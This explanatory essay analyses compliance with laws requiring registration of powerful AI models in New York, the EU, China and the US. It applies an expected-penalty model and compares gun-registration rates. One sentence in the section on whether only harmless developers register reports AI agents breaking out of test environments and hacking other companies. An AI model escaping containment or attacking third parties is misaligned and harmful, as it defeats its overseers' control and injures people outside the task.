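# Predicting compliance with mandatory registration of powerful AI models

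## What registering a powerful AI model involves

Registration is a legal duty to tell an authority that one owns, builds or operates something. Governments keep registers of companies, aircraft and, in many countries, firearms, and since 2023 several have tried requiring developers of the most capable AI models to register too. This is a light form of regulation, because registrants only have to submit their name, address and any other facts the law specifies, and they don't need approval to continue. The authority gets a list of developers, which is useful because training happens in private data centres and outsiders can see little of a developer's work before it releases a model.

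Licensing goes further than registration because it bars an activity until an authority approves it, and the authority can refuse. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to this in 2025. Their bill would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

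Unlike mandatory registration, voluntary pre-release testing imposes no legal duty on developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to new models before release. Testers with that kind of access can learn far more about a model than any register would hold, but a government that relies on such agreements learns mainly about the companies that choose to take part.

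### Training compute, compliance rate and coverage

A register of powerful models needs a test for "powerful", and most of the laws so far use training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The six is made up of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore comes to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is over the line in European law (10^25) and about an eighth of the way to the line in New York (10^26).

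Two further quantities describe how well a register works. The compliance rate is the share of those legally required to register who have done so. If a law binds ten developers and eight register, the rate is 80%. Coverage is the share of everything the register is meant to reveal that appears in it, whether or not the law requires it to be registered. Suppose the register is meant to reveal every developer with a model above 10^26 operations, and there are sixteen, but six fall below the law's revenue threshold. The same eight registrations then give coverage of 50%.

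A register can have perfect compliance and still miss much of what it was set up to show. The compliance rate can also change sharply because of one developer. If ten developers must register, one holdout lowers the rate by ten percentage points, whereas one holdout in a gun registry covering a million owners would barely change it.

### New York's register of developers

New York's register comes from the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed the amendment that finalized it. The registration duty is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

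New York requires only a "large frontier developer" to register. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives two tests for this status. The developer must have trained a frontier model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and it must have annual revenue above $500 million. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses the same two thresholds but creates no register. A developer that meets only the first test does not have to register in New York, but it must still publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

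The section also applies only to companies that build, release or run such a model at least partly in New York. On a natural reading, that includes a Californian or foreign company whose model New Yorkers can use.

What the developer files is called a disclosure statement, and it covers:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
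- its owners. A privately held developer lists everyone with a stake of 5% or more, now or in the preceding five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list shrinks to holders of 50% or more;
- three contact people, the first of whom answers inquiries from the state.

The register shows who is building frontier models and who owns the builders, but no item on the list concerns a model's name, training compute or capabilities. The office could require these details without new legislation, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and the office can write rules.

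The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The law defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, so a company that buys a frontier model but has never trained one may not have to register, even though the seller must file again.

Large frontier developers also pay pro rata shares of the cost of running the scheme. Each share is larger when the office knows about fewer developers, so those that file presumably have some reason to care whether others do. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, and can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without a filing.

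Like a licensing law, section 1428 provides that no large frontier developer "may develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file. The scheme is registration, however, because the section gives the office no power to judge a developer's merits and reject a truthful, paid-up filing. A developer can therefore comply by its own act, on the day it chooses.

Hochul announced on 21 September 2026 that the state would begin directing large developers to register in November, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026). The portal opened on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services, runs it. Developers have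 until 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, to register. As of early December 2026 that deadline has not passed, so New York has no compliance rate yet.

### The European Union's notifications

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, records models under Article 52. It treats the company as the model's "provider", meaning the party that develops the model and puts it on the European market. There is no revenue test.

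The procedure starts when a general-purpose model has what the Act calls high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* then requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. Unlike New York's statement, the notice must include information about the model itself, enough to show that it meets the condition.

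The two weeks can begin before the model exists. They run from the day the condition is met or the day "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first. Five thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about two months to perform 10^25 operations. Someone has to reserve those chips and plan the run beforehand, so a provider that has budgeted for a run well past the threshold already knows it will cross it. New York's definition, by contrast, depends on a model that the developer has already trained, and its filing is not tied to a particular training run.

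A provider may contest the classification by arguing that its model, although it meets the condition, exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU market. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if it does not substantiate its arguments well enough, the Commission rejects them and the classification stands. The provider must include these arguments in its notification, so it cannot avoid notifying by deciding privately that its model is harmless.

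The Commission may also designate a systemic-risk model itself if it learns of one that nobody has notified it about. It may designate a model below the compute threshold too, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using criteria that include the model's size, training data and number of users. The provider of a model designated on those criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

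Because of this power, an EU list can include models that the Commission found itself and whose providers never notified it, whereas New York's list can contain only developers that have filed. Counting the entries on an EU list would therefore give an idea of coverage but overstate compliance. To measure compliance, somebody would have to separate the models that providers reported from those the Commission found.

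Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to trade secrets and intellectual property. It is unclear whether this list exists. An unconfirmed claim online dates a first list to May 2026, but the Commission's page for Article 52, which shows the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, links to guidelines on the scope of the rules and not to a list. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* includes the duty to notify among the extra duties for systemic-risk models, along with risk assessment and incident reporting. All of these duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

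### China's filings and two American attempts

China has the oldest of the filing duties now in force, and it applies to services. Under interim measures that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people. The duty does not depend on training compute, so a modest chatbot with a public audience has to file, while a very large model that a company uses only in-house does not. The regulator publishes the names of the services that have completed the process. In practice, officials examine and test a service before it opens to the public, and a company that fails cannot launch it, so the system is closer to licensing than the word "filing" suggests.

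The United States had a federal reporting requirement for a little over a year. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to report their training activities, who held the finished model's parameters and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their existence, location and computing power. None of this information went on a public list. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

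A bill in Congress would restore a federal duty in a different form. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral that day to two House committees. The registration clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows New York's almost item by item, including the 5% and 50% ownership tests and the three contact people. Developers would file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, pay fees to cover the cost, and appear on a public list. They would renew every year, rather than every two years as in New York, and the fine for not filing would be ten times New York's.

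The larger change is in who must file. The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training has ended. But it replaces New York's revenue test with two others. Over the preceding 36 months, a company and its affiliates must have had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years is too small for New York's register but would be large enough for the federal one. A revenue test can miss heavily funded companies that have little to sell yet, and the spending test partly closes that gap.

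Developers would have to start filing a year after enactment or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Even if Congress passed the bill on the first day of 2027, the federal list would stay empty until 2028 unless developers filed early. The bill might also remove the list that New York is now compiling. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes a clause that would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on transparency about catastrophic AI risk, and it names New York's RAISE Act among the clause's targets. Developers would not need permission to begin, but a separate section would let the Secretary of Commerce, on a written finding, suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

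### Developers, models and services

| Scheme | What enters the record | What triggers the duty | Public list |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1428 | Developer | Model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Yes, of those that have filed |
| EU, Article 52 | Model | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Required |
| China, 2023 measures | Service and its algorithm | Public service able to influence opinion | Yes |
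| US executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | Model; also large computing clusters | Model above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer | Model above 10^26 operations, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Would be required |

The choice of unit changes what a compliance rate means. Suppose a company has four models above every threshold and one public chatbot built on the smallest of them. It owes New York one filing and the EU four notices. If it offered the chatbot in China, it would owe one filing there, which would not cover the three larger models. If the company ignored all of these duties, New York's count would be short by one and the EU's by four. If it notified the EU of only three models, the EU's compliance rate would fall but New York's would not change, because New York does not require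 a separate filing for each model.

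## The choice between registering and staying silent

A company required to register a model can do so or stay silent. Economists usually analyse such a choice by comparing what the company is likely to lose under each option, using a model that began in the study of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than that of spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders need no unusual motives and differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose.

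Suppose an offence brings in an income Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is worth f in money. The offender's expected utility is then

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the value the person puts on a sum of money. Raising p or f makes the offence less attractive. If the offender is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters, a 10% chance of a $1 million fine deters exactly as much as a 1% chance of a $10 million fine. A government could then save on police and courts by catching few offenders and punishing them heavily, as Becker pointed out. People who dislike risk respond more to a bigger fine than to a proportionate rise in the chance of conviction, and people who like risk respond less. Becker cited work on seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, but burglars and car thieves are a poor guide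 to companies with legal departments.

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer decides how much income to declare, knowing that an audit would lead to a penalty on any undeclared income. The taxpayer gains, on average, by hiding some income if the chance of an audit multiplied by the penalty rate is below the tax rate. With a tax rate of 30% and a penalty of 60% of hidden income (in place of the tax), this is true whenever the chance of an audit is under 50%. Most tax offices audit far fewer than half of returns, but most people still declare most of their income, so the model must leave out something that affects compliance.

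Sandmo's later review, *An Evasive Topic*, gives particular attention to the decision whether to evade at all, which economists call the extensive margin. Registration is nearly always a decision of this kind, since a developer can't put half of itself on a register. It only has to compare two totals, and it registers when

k + b < p·f + m

For a developer that registers, k is the cost of filing, including any fee, and b is the expected burden of being known to the state. For one that stays silent, p is the chance that the authority finds and penalises it, f is the penalty, and m is what it loses even if it isn't penalised, such as business from customers who refuse to deal with unregistered developers. All amounts cover the same year.

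### New York and EU penalties in the formula

New York's fine of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 for a developer that goes a full year without registering. That is about 0.07% of the $500 million in annual revenue that brings a developer under the law.

EU fines can be much higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. If we ignore exchange rates, any company large enough for New York's register therefore faces an EU maximum of at least 15 million.

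Suppose that registering would cost a developer 2 million a year (an invented figure, in either currency), including the cost of filing, and that the developer would lose no customers by staying silent. The table shows how likely detection would have to be for registering to be cheaper.

| Penalty for a year of silence | Amount | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| New York, daily fine only | 0.365 million | Not enough even at 100% |
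| New York, daily fine plus the attorney general's maximum for a first violation | 1.365 million | Not enough even at 100% |
| New York, daily fine plus the attorney general's maximum for a later violation | 3.365 million | 59% |
| EU maximum, turnover up to €500 million | 15 million | 13% |
| EU maximum, turnover of €10 billion | 300 million | 0.7% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the EU's fines, because it uses the maximum amounts. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, hear its side, and consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider that notified a month late and apologised would presumably pay far less than €15 million. If it expected to pay €1 million, the EU's fine would fail the same test as New York's.

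The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, but the Commission has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers that stayed silent during the first year faced no immediate fine, so those that notified had some other reason to do so.

A silent provider may also have to make the choice more than once. The European Commission can demand information from a provider it suspects, and can fine it separately for refusing or giving a misleading answer. By then, detection is much more likely than when the provider first kept quiet. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Losing the European market could cost a large developer more than the fine.

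New York's attorney general can also sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under section 1427, which the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) reproduces. The grounds include failing to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the law requires. A disclosure statement arguably counts as such a document, though a developer could reply that section 1428 has its own penalty for not filing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the 2026 amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million. In the example above, a $10 million penalty would be enough on its own to favor registering once the chance of detection passed 20%.

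A developer that stays silent to avoid the registration fee saves nothing if the office finds it, because the office can add an amount equal to the unpaid assessments to its fine. The ban on operating without a current filing matters more, since paying $1,000 a day does not entitle a company to keep operating. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business that persistently acts illegally, and an unregistered developer would be an obvious candidate. If a company with $500 million in annual revenue earned 5% of it in New York, an order keeping it out of the state for a month would cost it about $2.1 million in sales, nearly six times a full year of daily fines. No court has yet considered such an order under the RAISE Act, so it is hard to say how much the possibility influences developers.

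The formula also overstates the benefit of staying silent. It assumes that a developer can pay its fine and go on avoiding the burden b, but an office that has just fined a developer knows that it exists. If discovery brings the whole burden as well as the fine, the chance of detection needed in the example falls from 13% to 12% for the €15 million fine. For New York's daily fine, it falls from above 100%, which is impossible, to about 85%. New York's fine adds little deterrence, but a developer has little to gain from hiding when the office is almost certain to find it, and this is probably the position of the best-known AI companies in New York.

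### Ignorance, norms and organised refusal

A company that has never heard of a rule can't weigh the consequences of breaking it. The best-known test of how much this matters comes from the Toxics Release Inventory, an American register of industrial pollution. Congress created the reporting duty in 1986 in response to the Bhopal chemical disaster (Abell, *Emergency Planning and Community Right to Know*). Factories above certain thresholds had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) what they released.

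GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported in 1991 that at least 10,000 of the 30,000 facilities required to report had not done so, which puts the compliance rate at two-thirds or less. Coverage was lower still, because thousands of non-manufacturers, including federal facilities, did not have to report. GAO also found that the EPA had penalised few of the facilities that failed to report, partly because of a backlog of cases. On these facts alone, Becker's model could explain the factories' silence as a response to a tiny expected penalty.

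Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, tested that explanation against ignorance, using data on Minnesota facilities from 1991. Official records show only detected violations, so a factory with a clean record may have complied or escaped notice. Brehm and Hamilton therefore adapted detection controlled estimation, a statistical method that estimates the chance of a violation and the chance of its detection together. They also modelled whether the law applied to each facility.

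Brehm and Hamilton found that traits associated with ignorance of the duty explained violations better than traits associated with deliberate evasion. The violators tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts of toxins. This evidence is indirect, because small size is consistent with both ignorance and evasion. A small factory is less likely to employ someone who reads environmental regulations, but it may also expect fewer inspections and find the paperwork more expensive relative to its business. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to raise compliance with fines alone. If 60% of the 10,000 missing facilities had never heard of the duty (an invented share), even a fine that made all the others report would have raised compliance only to 80%.

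Ignorance of the law is unlikely among the largest AI developers, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training and employs its own lobbyists will know about the law. It is more plausible near the thresholds. A firm might fine-tune another company's very large model without adding up the operations, or a foreign developer might not realise that having a few users in New York can make the law apply. A letter would resolve most of these cases more cheaply than a prosecution.

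A developer can benefit from not knowing whether it has to register. If it never estimates its training compute, investigators won't find an estimate showing that it knew. This is riskier in the EU, where a provider that should have known can still be fined for negligence.

Social norms encourage firms to register. Becker's full model included a person's willingness to break the law in a catch-all variable, which the simple formula for registration omits. Many firms file because their compliance staff do so routinely, without ever calculating p·f. News of another firm's fine may mainly remind them to check their own paperwork or reassure them that they were not foolish to comply. This helps explain why a weak fine like New York's need not leave the register mostly empty.

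Organised refusal can undo that. The formula treats p as fixed, but an authority with the staff for five cases a year can pursue all of five refusers and only 1% of five hundred. Each person who joins a boycott therefore makes it safer for the next to join, as some gun owners have understood. AI developers are too few to overwhelm an office this way, but they could refuse together while they challenge the law. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a task force to contest state AI laws (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If a developer thinks there is an even chance that the courts will strike down New York's law before anyone collects a penalty, it will count the penalty at half its face value.

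### Leaks and later uses of a register

The term b is the hardest to estimate, because most of it lies in the future. Registrants worry that their details will become public and that the state will later use the register for another purpose, both of which have happened to gun owners.

In June 2022 the California Department of Justice launched a website about firearms and accidentally exposed the names, addresses and birth dates of people who had applied to carry concealed weapons. An outside investigation found that this affected about 192,000 people. Registration data can also be made public legally. In December 2012 a newspaper in the New York suburbs used public-records law to publish a map of pistol permit holders in two counties. The state legislature responded the next month by letting permit holders ask for confidentiality, but the map had already circulated.

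New York City began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967 and later used the records to enforce a ban. In 1991 it banned many semi-automatic models, and the police wrote to registered owners, telling them to surrender the guns, disable them or take them out of the city. When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, it did not have to search for them because police certificates already listed who owned which. Owners handed in about 162,000 in exchange for compensation. The British records came from licensing rather than registration in the sense used here, but they were just as useful for collecting the guns.

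These are selected cases, and plenty of registers have never leaked or led to a ban, so they show that b is above zero but not how large it is. For AI, a rough estimate might add two risks. If a leak has a 1% yearly chance and would cost a developer 50 million, it adds 0.5 million to the burden. If registering raises the yearly chance that a new rule reaches the developer by half a percentage point, and the rule would cost 300 million, that adds another 1.5 million. The total is the 2 million in the earlier example. All four inputs are guesses, but they show how a small change in a remote risk can outweigh New York's fine.

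The harm from a leak depends on what the register holds. The sensitive part of New York's statement is the list of owners. The law expressly withholds only contact details from the public, so a private company can't be certain that its investors' names will stay confidential. An EU notification contains technical evidence about a model, which would interest a competitor more. A leak also becomes more likely as more offices hold copies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure channel, an existing platform for financial regulators, though the proposal doesn't cover registration.

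Developers also have some reason to expect later use of their registrations. New York's new office will recommend changes to the RAISE Act, Spangler reports, and Governor Hochul has said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". In July 2026 she ordered a year-long moratorium on building large data centres. Some supporters of registration openly regard it as a first step. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment, calls it "an important foundational step" towards licensing where policymakers and the public see a need for it.

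Staying off the register would not necessarily protect a developer. Gun registration changes what the police can do because they are unlikely to know about a gun in a wardrobe unless its owner reports it. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and a famous chatbot is already visible, and a law requiring kill switches would apply to it whether or not it had registered. Registering probably adds little to such a company's burden. Fear of how the register might later be used should matter more to obscure developers and for models that nobody outside the company has seen.

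### Whether only the harmless register

Critics of gun registers often object that criminals don't register their guns, and the same objection applies to registering AI models. If the developers who register are the ones who would have behaved well anyway, the register lists those the state least needs to watch.

Hadfield and colleagues concede that most if not all compliance is likely to come from people who mean no harm. They argue that this makes refusal informative, because a developer that won't meet even a minimal requirement warrants closer scrutiny.

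The strength of that signal depends on how many harmless developers also fail to register. Suppose 100 developers are required to register and 10 of them have something serious to hide. If 90% of the harmless developers register but only 20% of the others do, 9 harmless developers and 8 with something to hide remain unregistered. An investigator who picks an unregistered developer at random has a 47% chance of finding a real problem, compared with 10% before the register existed. If a third of the harmless developers fail to register, as in the toxics inventory, the unregistered group grows to 38 and the investigator's chance drops to 21%. Writing to everyone who may have overlooked the duty would therefore improve the signal as well as the compliance rate, because developers who still don't register after a letter are less likely to have simply overlooked it.

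The reply has a larger gap. A register doesn't list the developers missing from it, so an authority can treat refusal as a warning only if it learns from another source that the developer exists and knows that the developer had a duty to file. A secretive group with a powerful model and no revenue has no duty to file in New York, so its absence from the register isn't evidence of bad intent. Hadfield and colleagues would add pressure from customers by making it unlawful to use an unregistered model, which raises m, but a group that uses its model only in-house has no customers to lose.

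The objection is right about developers who are determined to hide, but it is weaker as an argument against having a register, because it assumes that the danger comes from them. Hochul's announcement in September 2026 followed several incidents in which developers' AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Anthropic, which also reported blocking attempts to misuse its models, operates openly. Accidents at a company that complies with every filing requirement can still harm other people, and a state that wants to reach that company quickly needs to know whom to contact.

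## How many firearm owners register

Almost all gun owners registered in some places that required it, but only a few percent seem to have done so in others. The lowest figures come from American laws on particular kinds of weapon, and the highest from countries that already had records of the owners. The American rates are estimates, because the authorities know how many guns people registered but nobody knows how many the law covered.

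### Low counts in the United States

New York's SAFE Act, passed in January 2013, banned the sale of "assault weapons", meaning guns that take a detachable magazine and have at least one military-style feature, such as a folding stock. People who already owned one could keep it if they registered it with the state police by April 2014. The police released the registration figures in 2016, and The Trace, a news site that covers guns, reported that 23,847 owners had registered 44,485 weapons. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, estimated that there were up to one million such weapons in the state.

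Connecticut passed a similar law in April 2013, and owners registered more than 50,000 weapons. A *Hartford Courant* columnist, citing industry analysts, wrote that the number still unregistered was "perhaps as high as 350,000".

California's first registration window lasted a year and closed in 1990, by which time owners had registered about 7,000 of an estimated 300,000 weapons. The Trace doesn't say who made that estimate. The state's register later grew to 145,253 guns, but California had by then expanded the list of weapons it covered, so the growth doesn't show how many of the original owners registered late.

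The largest American attempt at registration concerned pistols with stabilizing braces, attachments first designed to help people with limited strength fire a heavy pistol. Many shooters instead rest the brace against the shoulder like a rifle stock. In January 2023 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) adopted a rule that treated most braced pistols as short-barrelled rifles, which owners must register under a 1934 law. ATF waived the usual $200 tax for anyone who applied by 31 May. It had received 255,162 applications by 1 June, according to a spokesman's statement reproduced in Huffman (2023).

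| Register | Count | Assumed total | Source of the total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2013 law | 44,485 | 1 million | NSSF | 4.4% |
| Connecticut, 2013 law | 50,000 | 400,000 | Industry analysts, upper figure | 12.5% |
| California, window to 1990 | 7,000 | 300,000 | Unknown | 2.3% |
| US pistol braces, 2023 | 255,162 | 3 million | ATF, lower figure | 8.5% |
| US pistol braces, 2023 | 255,162 | 7 million | ATF, upper figure | 3.6% |
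| US pistol braces, 2023 | 255,162 | 40 million | Congressional Research Service, upper figure | 0.6% |

### Totals that nobody has counted

New York's 4.4% depends on an estimate of one million from the NSSF, which represents companies that make and sell guns. The NSSF has an interest in a large estimate because a high total makes a registration law look futile. The estimate could still be right, but what it counts has become less clear as people repeated it. The Trace gives it as the number of New Yorkers who own such weapons, while Smith (2019), in *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act*, gives it as the number of weapons. The people who registered had nearly two weapons each, so if the million refers to owners, only 2.4% of them registered. Reason's *Not Many People Obeying New York State "Assault Weapon" Registration* quotes a newspaper that credits a similar figure to "law enforcement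 experts". Someone who read all three might think that several sources had arrived at the number independently, when there may be only one estimate.

New York's registration rate would be 8.9% if the true total was half the NSSF's figure, and 17.8% if it was a quarter. The rate would reach 50% only if the total was about 89,000, less than a tenth of the NSSF's estimate. We can therefore safely conclude that most of these guns were not registered, but not that the rate was 4%.

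Connecticut and New York can be compared without estimating how many of these guns each state had. Connecticut has about a fifth of New York's population, as Reason points out, yet its residents registered more weapons, or more than five times as many per resident. Unless people in Connecticut owned these guns at five times New York's rate, they registered a larger share of them. The two industry estimates of total ownership are also hard to reconcile. Adjusted for population, 400,000 guns in Connecticut would be equivalent to two million in New York, twice the NSSF's estimate for that state.

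ATF's estimate of three to seven million braced guns has a clearer origin. To work out the cost of its own rule, the agency estimated how many such guns manufacturers had produced between 2012 and 2021. The Congressional Research Service gave a range of 10 to 40 million. GunsAmerica's *Of the 40 Million Pistol Braces In Circulation* used the top of that range in its headline, but as a count of braces. The number of braces is a poor measure of the number of affected guns, since an owner may have braces that aren't attached to a gun.

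The Reload's *Biden Brace Ban Sees Massive Non-Compliance, Drives Gun Group Signups* combined the two agencies' figures into a registration rate of 0.6% to 8%. Nearly three years later, US Senator Cassidy (2026) repeated that range in *Cassidy Letter to ATF on Braced Pistols*, describing it as the share of guns "successfully registered". But the 255,162 were applications, and ATF still had not processed many of them in late 2025, when it gave applicants until 10 November to withdraw them.

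### Lawful ways to stay off a register

A gun missing from a register isn't necessarily illegal. ATF's *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached “Stabilizing Braces”* (2026) lists four other ways owners could comply with the brace rule: fit a barrel of at least 16 inches, permanently remove or alter the brace, hand the gun in, or destroy it. Removing a brace at home leaves no record. If there were three million affected guns and owners removed the brace from two million, the duty to register would have applied to only one million, and the compliance rate would have been 26% rather than 8.5%. New York's figures have a similar weakness, because owners could modify a gun so it no longer met the definition.

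Owners of braced pistols also had good reason to doubt that the rule would last. Opponents sued within weeks. On 23 May 2023, eight days before the deadline, a federal appeals court stopped ATF from enforcing the rule against the plaintiffs in one case. By mid-June, court orders protected the members of four national advocacy groups, among others. One of them, the Second Amendment Foundation, told The Reload that about 20,000 people had joined since it won its order. Some of these people may have seen joining as an easier way to protect themselves than registering.

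Registration wasn't free even without the tax. ATF now estimates the form takes 3.78 hours, including getting fingerprints and photographs, and puts the cost of the whole application at $165. Many owners may not have known whether they had to file one. Under the rule, six factors determined whether a braced pistol counted as a rifle, and a federal court in Texas called them "impermissibly vague". The court struck down the rule in June 2024. ATF says it never actively enforced the rule and investigated nobody solely for having a braced gun.

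The Reload read the low count as mass refusal in spite of a free and well-staffed process. Many owners may have refused, but others may have removed their braces, misunderstood the rule or waited for the courts. The figures don't show how many owners did each.

Refusal is a more plausible explanation in New York. The statistics became public only because a radio host sued the state for them. Smith reports that the host's lawyer, Paloma Capanna, called the low count "a massive act of civil disobedience" and argued that gun owners knew about the law. Capanna was not neutral, but 52 of the state's 62 counties had passed resolutions against the SAFE Act. In Ulster County, where owners had registered 463 weapons, the sheriff said his deputies were "not actively out looking to enforce any aspect" of the law.

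By mid-2016, police across the state had arrested 11 people for failing to register an otherwise legal assault weapon. That is one arrest for every 87,000 unregistered weapons if the NSSF's total was right, and one for every 19,000 even if the true total was only a quarter of the NSSF's. In Becker's model, a heavier penalty would have made little difference because the chance of punishment was close to zero.

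Police had made 11,893 arrests under the Act by February 2017, according to PolitiFact, about 80% of them in New York City, but hardly any were for failure to register. Some upstate sheriffs told PolitiFact that they had made few arrests because residents obeyed the law. That may be true of the Act's rules on sales, but it is hard to reconcile with how few weapons people registered.

### Brazil's second registration

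Brazil got a much higher response in 2023, when it required owners to register guns that were mostly on file already. Private gun ownership had grown quickly under President Jair Bolsonaro, and the army kept the records for hunters, sport shooters and collectors. On his first day in office, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed a decree that moved the information to the Federal Police. Under *Decreto nº 11.366* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023), as later amended, owners had to enter every weapon acquired since May 2019 in the police system by 3 May 2023, even if another system already listed it.

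Owners were slow to register at first. They had filed about 68,000 requests when Congresso em Foco reported that many were waiting for the Supreme Court to consider the decree. Flávio Dino, the justice minister, expected requests to rise steeply after the court had considered it. Requests did rise steeply, although the approaching deadline must have helped. Before the final deadline, Dino told legislators that owners had registered 824,064 weapons, compared with 772,000 in the army's system, according to a later report by Congresso em Foco.

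Taken literally, those figures give a compliance rate of 107%. The army's list was evidently incomplete, so an official total can be wrong too. Dino attributed the excess to illegal weapons coming to light. Bad record-keeping is at least as likely, because the Justice Ministry said the army had quietly added nearly 200,000 guns to its database shortly before the deadline. Latin Times reported a final count of 939,154 registered guns. Adding the army's late entries to its earlier total gives about 970,000 guns and a rate of around 97%. Two Brazilian non-profits estimated that the figures omitted about 100,000 more guns, which would lower the rate to about 88%.

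Either rate is far above any in the American cases, but registration was easier to achieve in Brazil. The state already had records of most of the owners it was asking to register and of their weapons, so an owner who ignored the decree would show up as a mismatch between two government databases. We can infer little from the result about guns that no authority had ever recorded. The count also can't be compared with all licensed weapons. Correio Braziliense (2024) reported that Brazil's 783,000 hunters, shooters and collectors had 1.4 million registered guns, a total that presumably includes many bought before May 2019.

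### New Zealand's five-year registration

New Zealand has long required a licence to own a firearm, so the authorities knew who could have one, but they had no record of who owned most guns. The country opened a firearms register on 24 June 2023. According to the Firearms Safety Authority, the regulator at the time, individuals have until 24 June 2028 to register their guns or declare that they have none, and businesses have until 24 June 2029.

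Registration is free, but some owners must do it early. According to TheLawyerMag's *Government releases regulations for the first comprehensive Digital Firearms Registry*, anyone who buys a firearm must register it within 30 days, along with every other gun they own. Someone who buys one new rifle may therefore have to register all their older guns years before the final deadline.

| Date | Licence holders registered | Share of licence holders | Firearms registered |
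|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | About 23,000 | Close to 10% | More than 100,000 |
| 22 June 2026 | 138,115 | 63% | 683,435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 153,311 | 70% | 715,982 |

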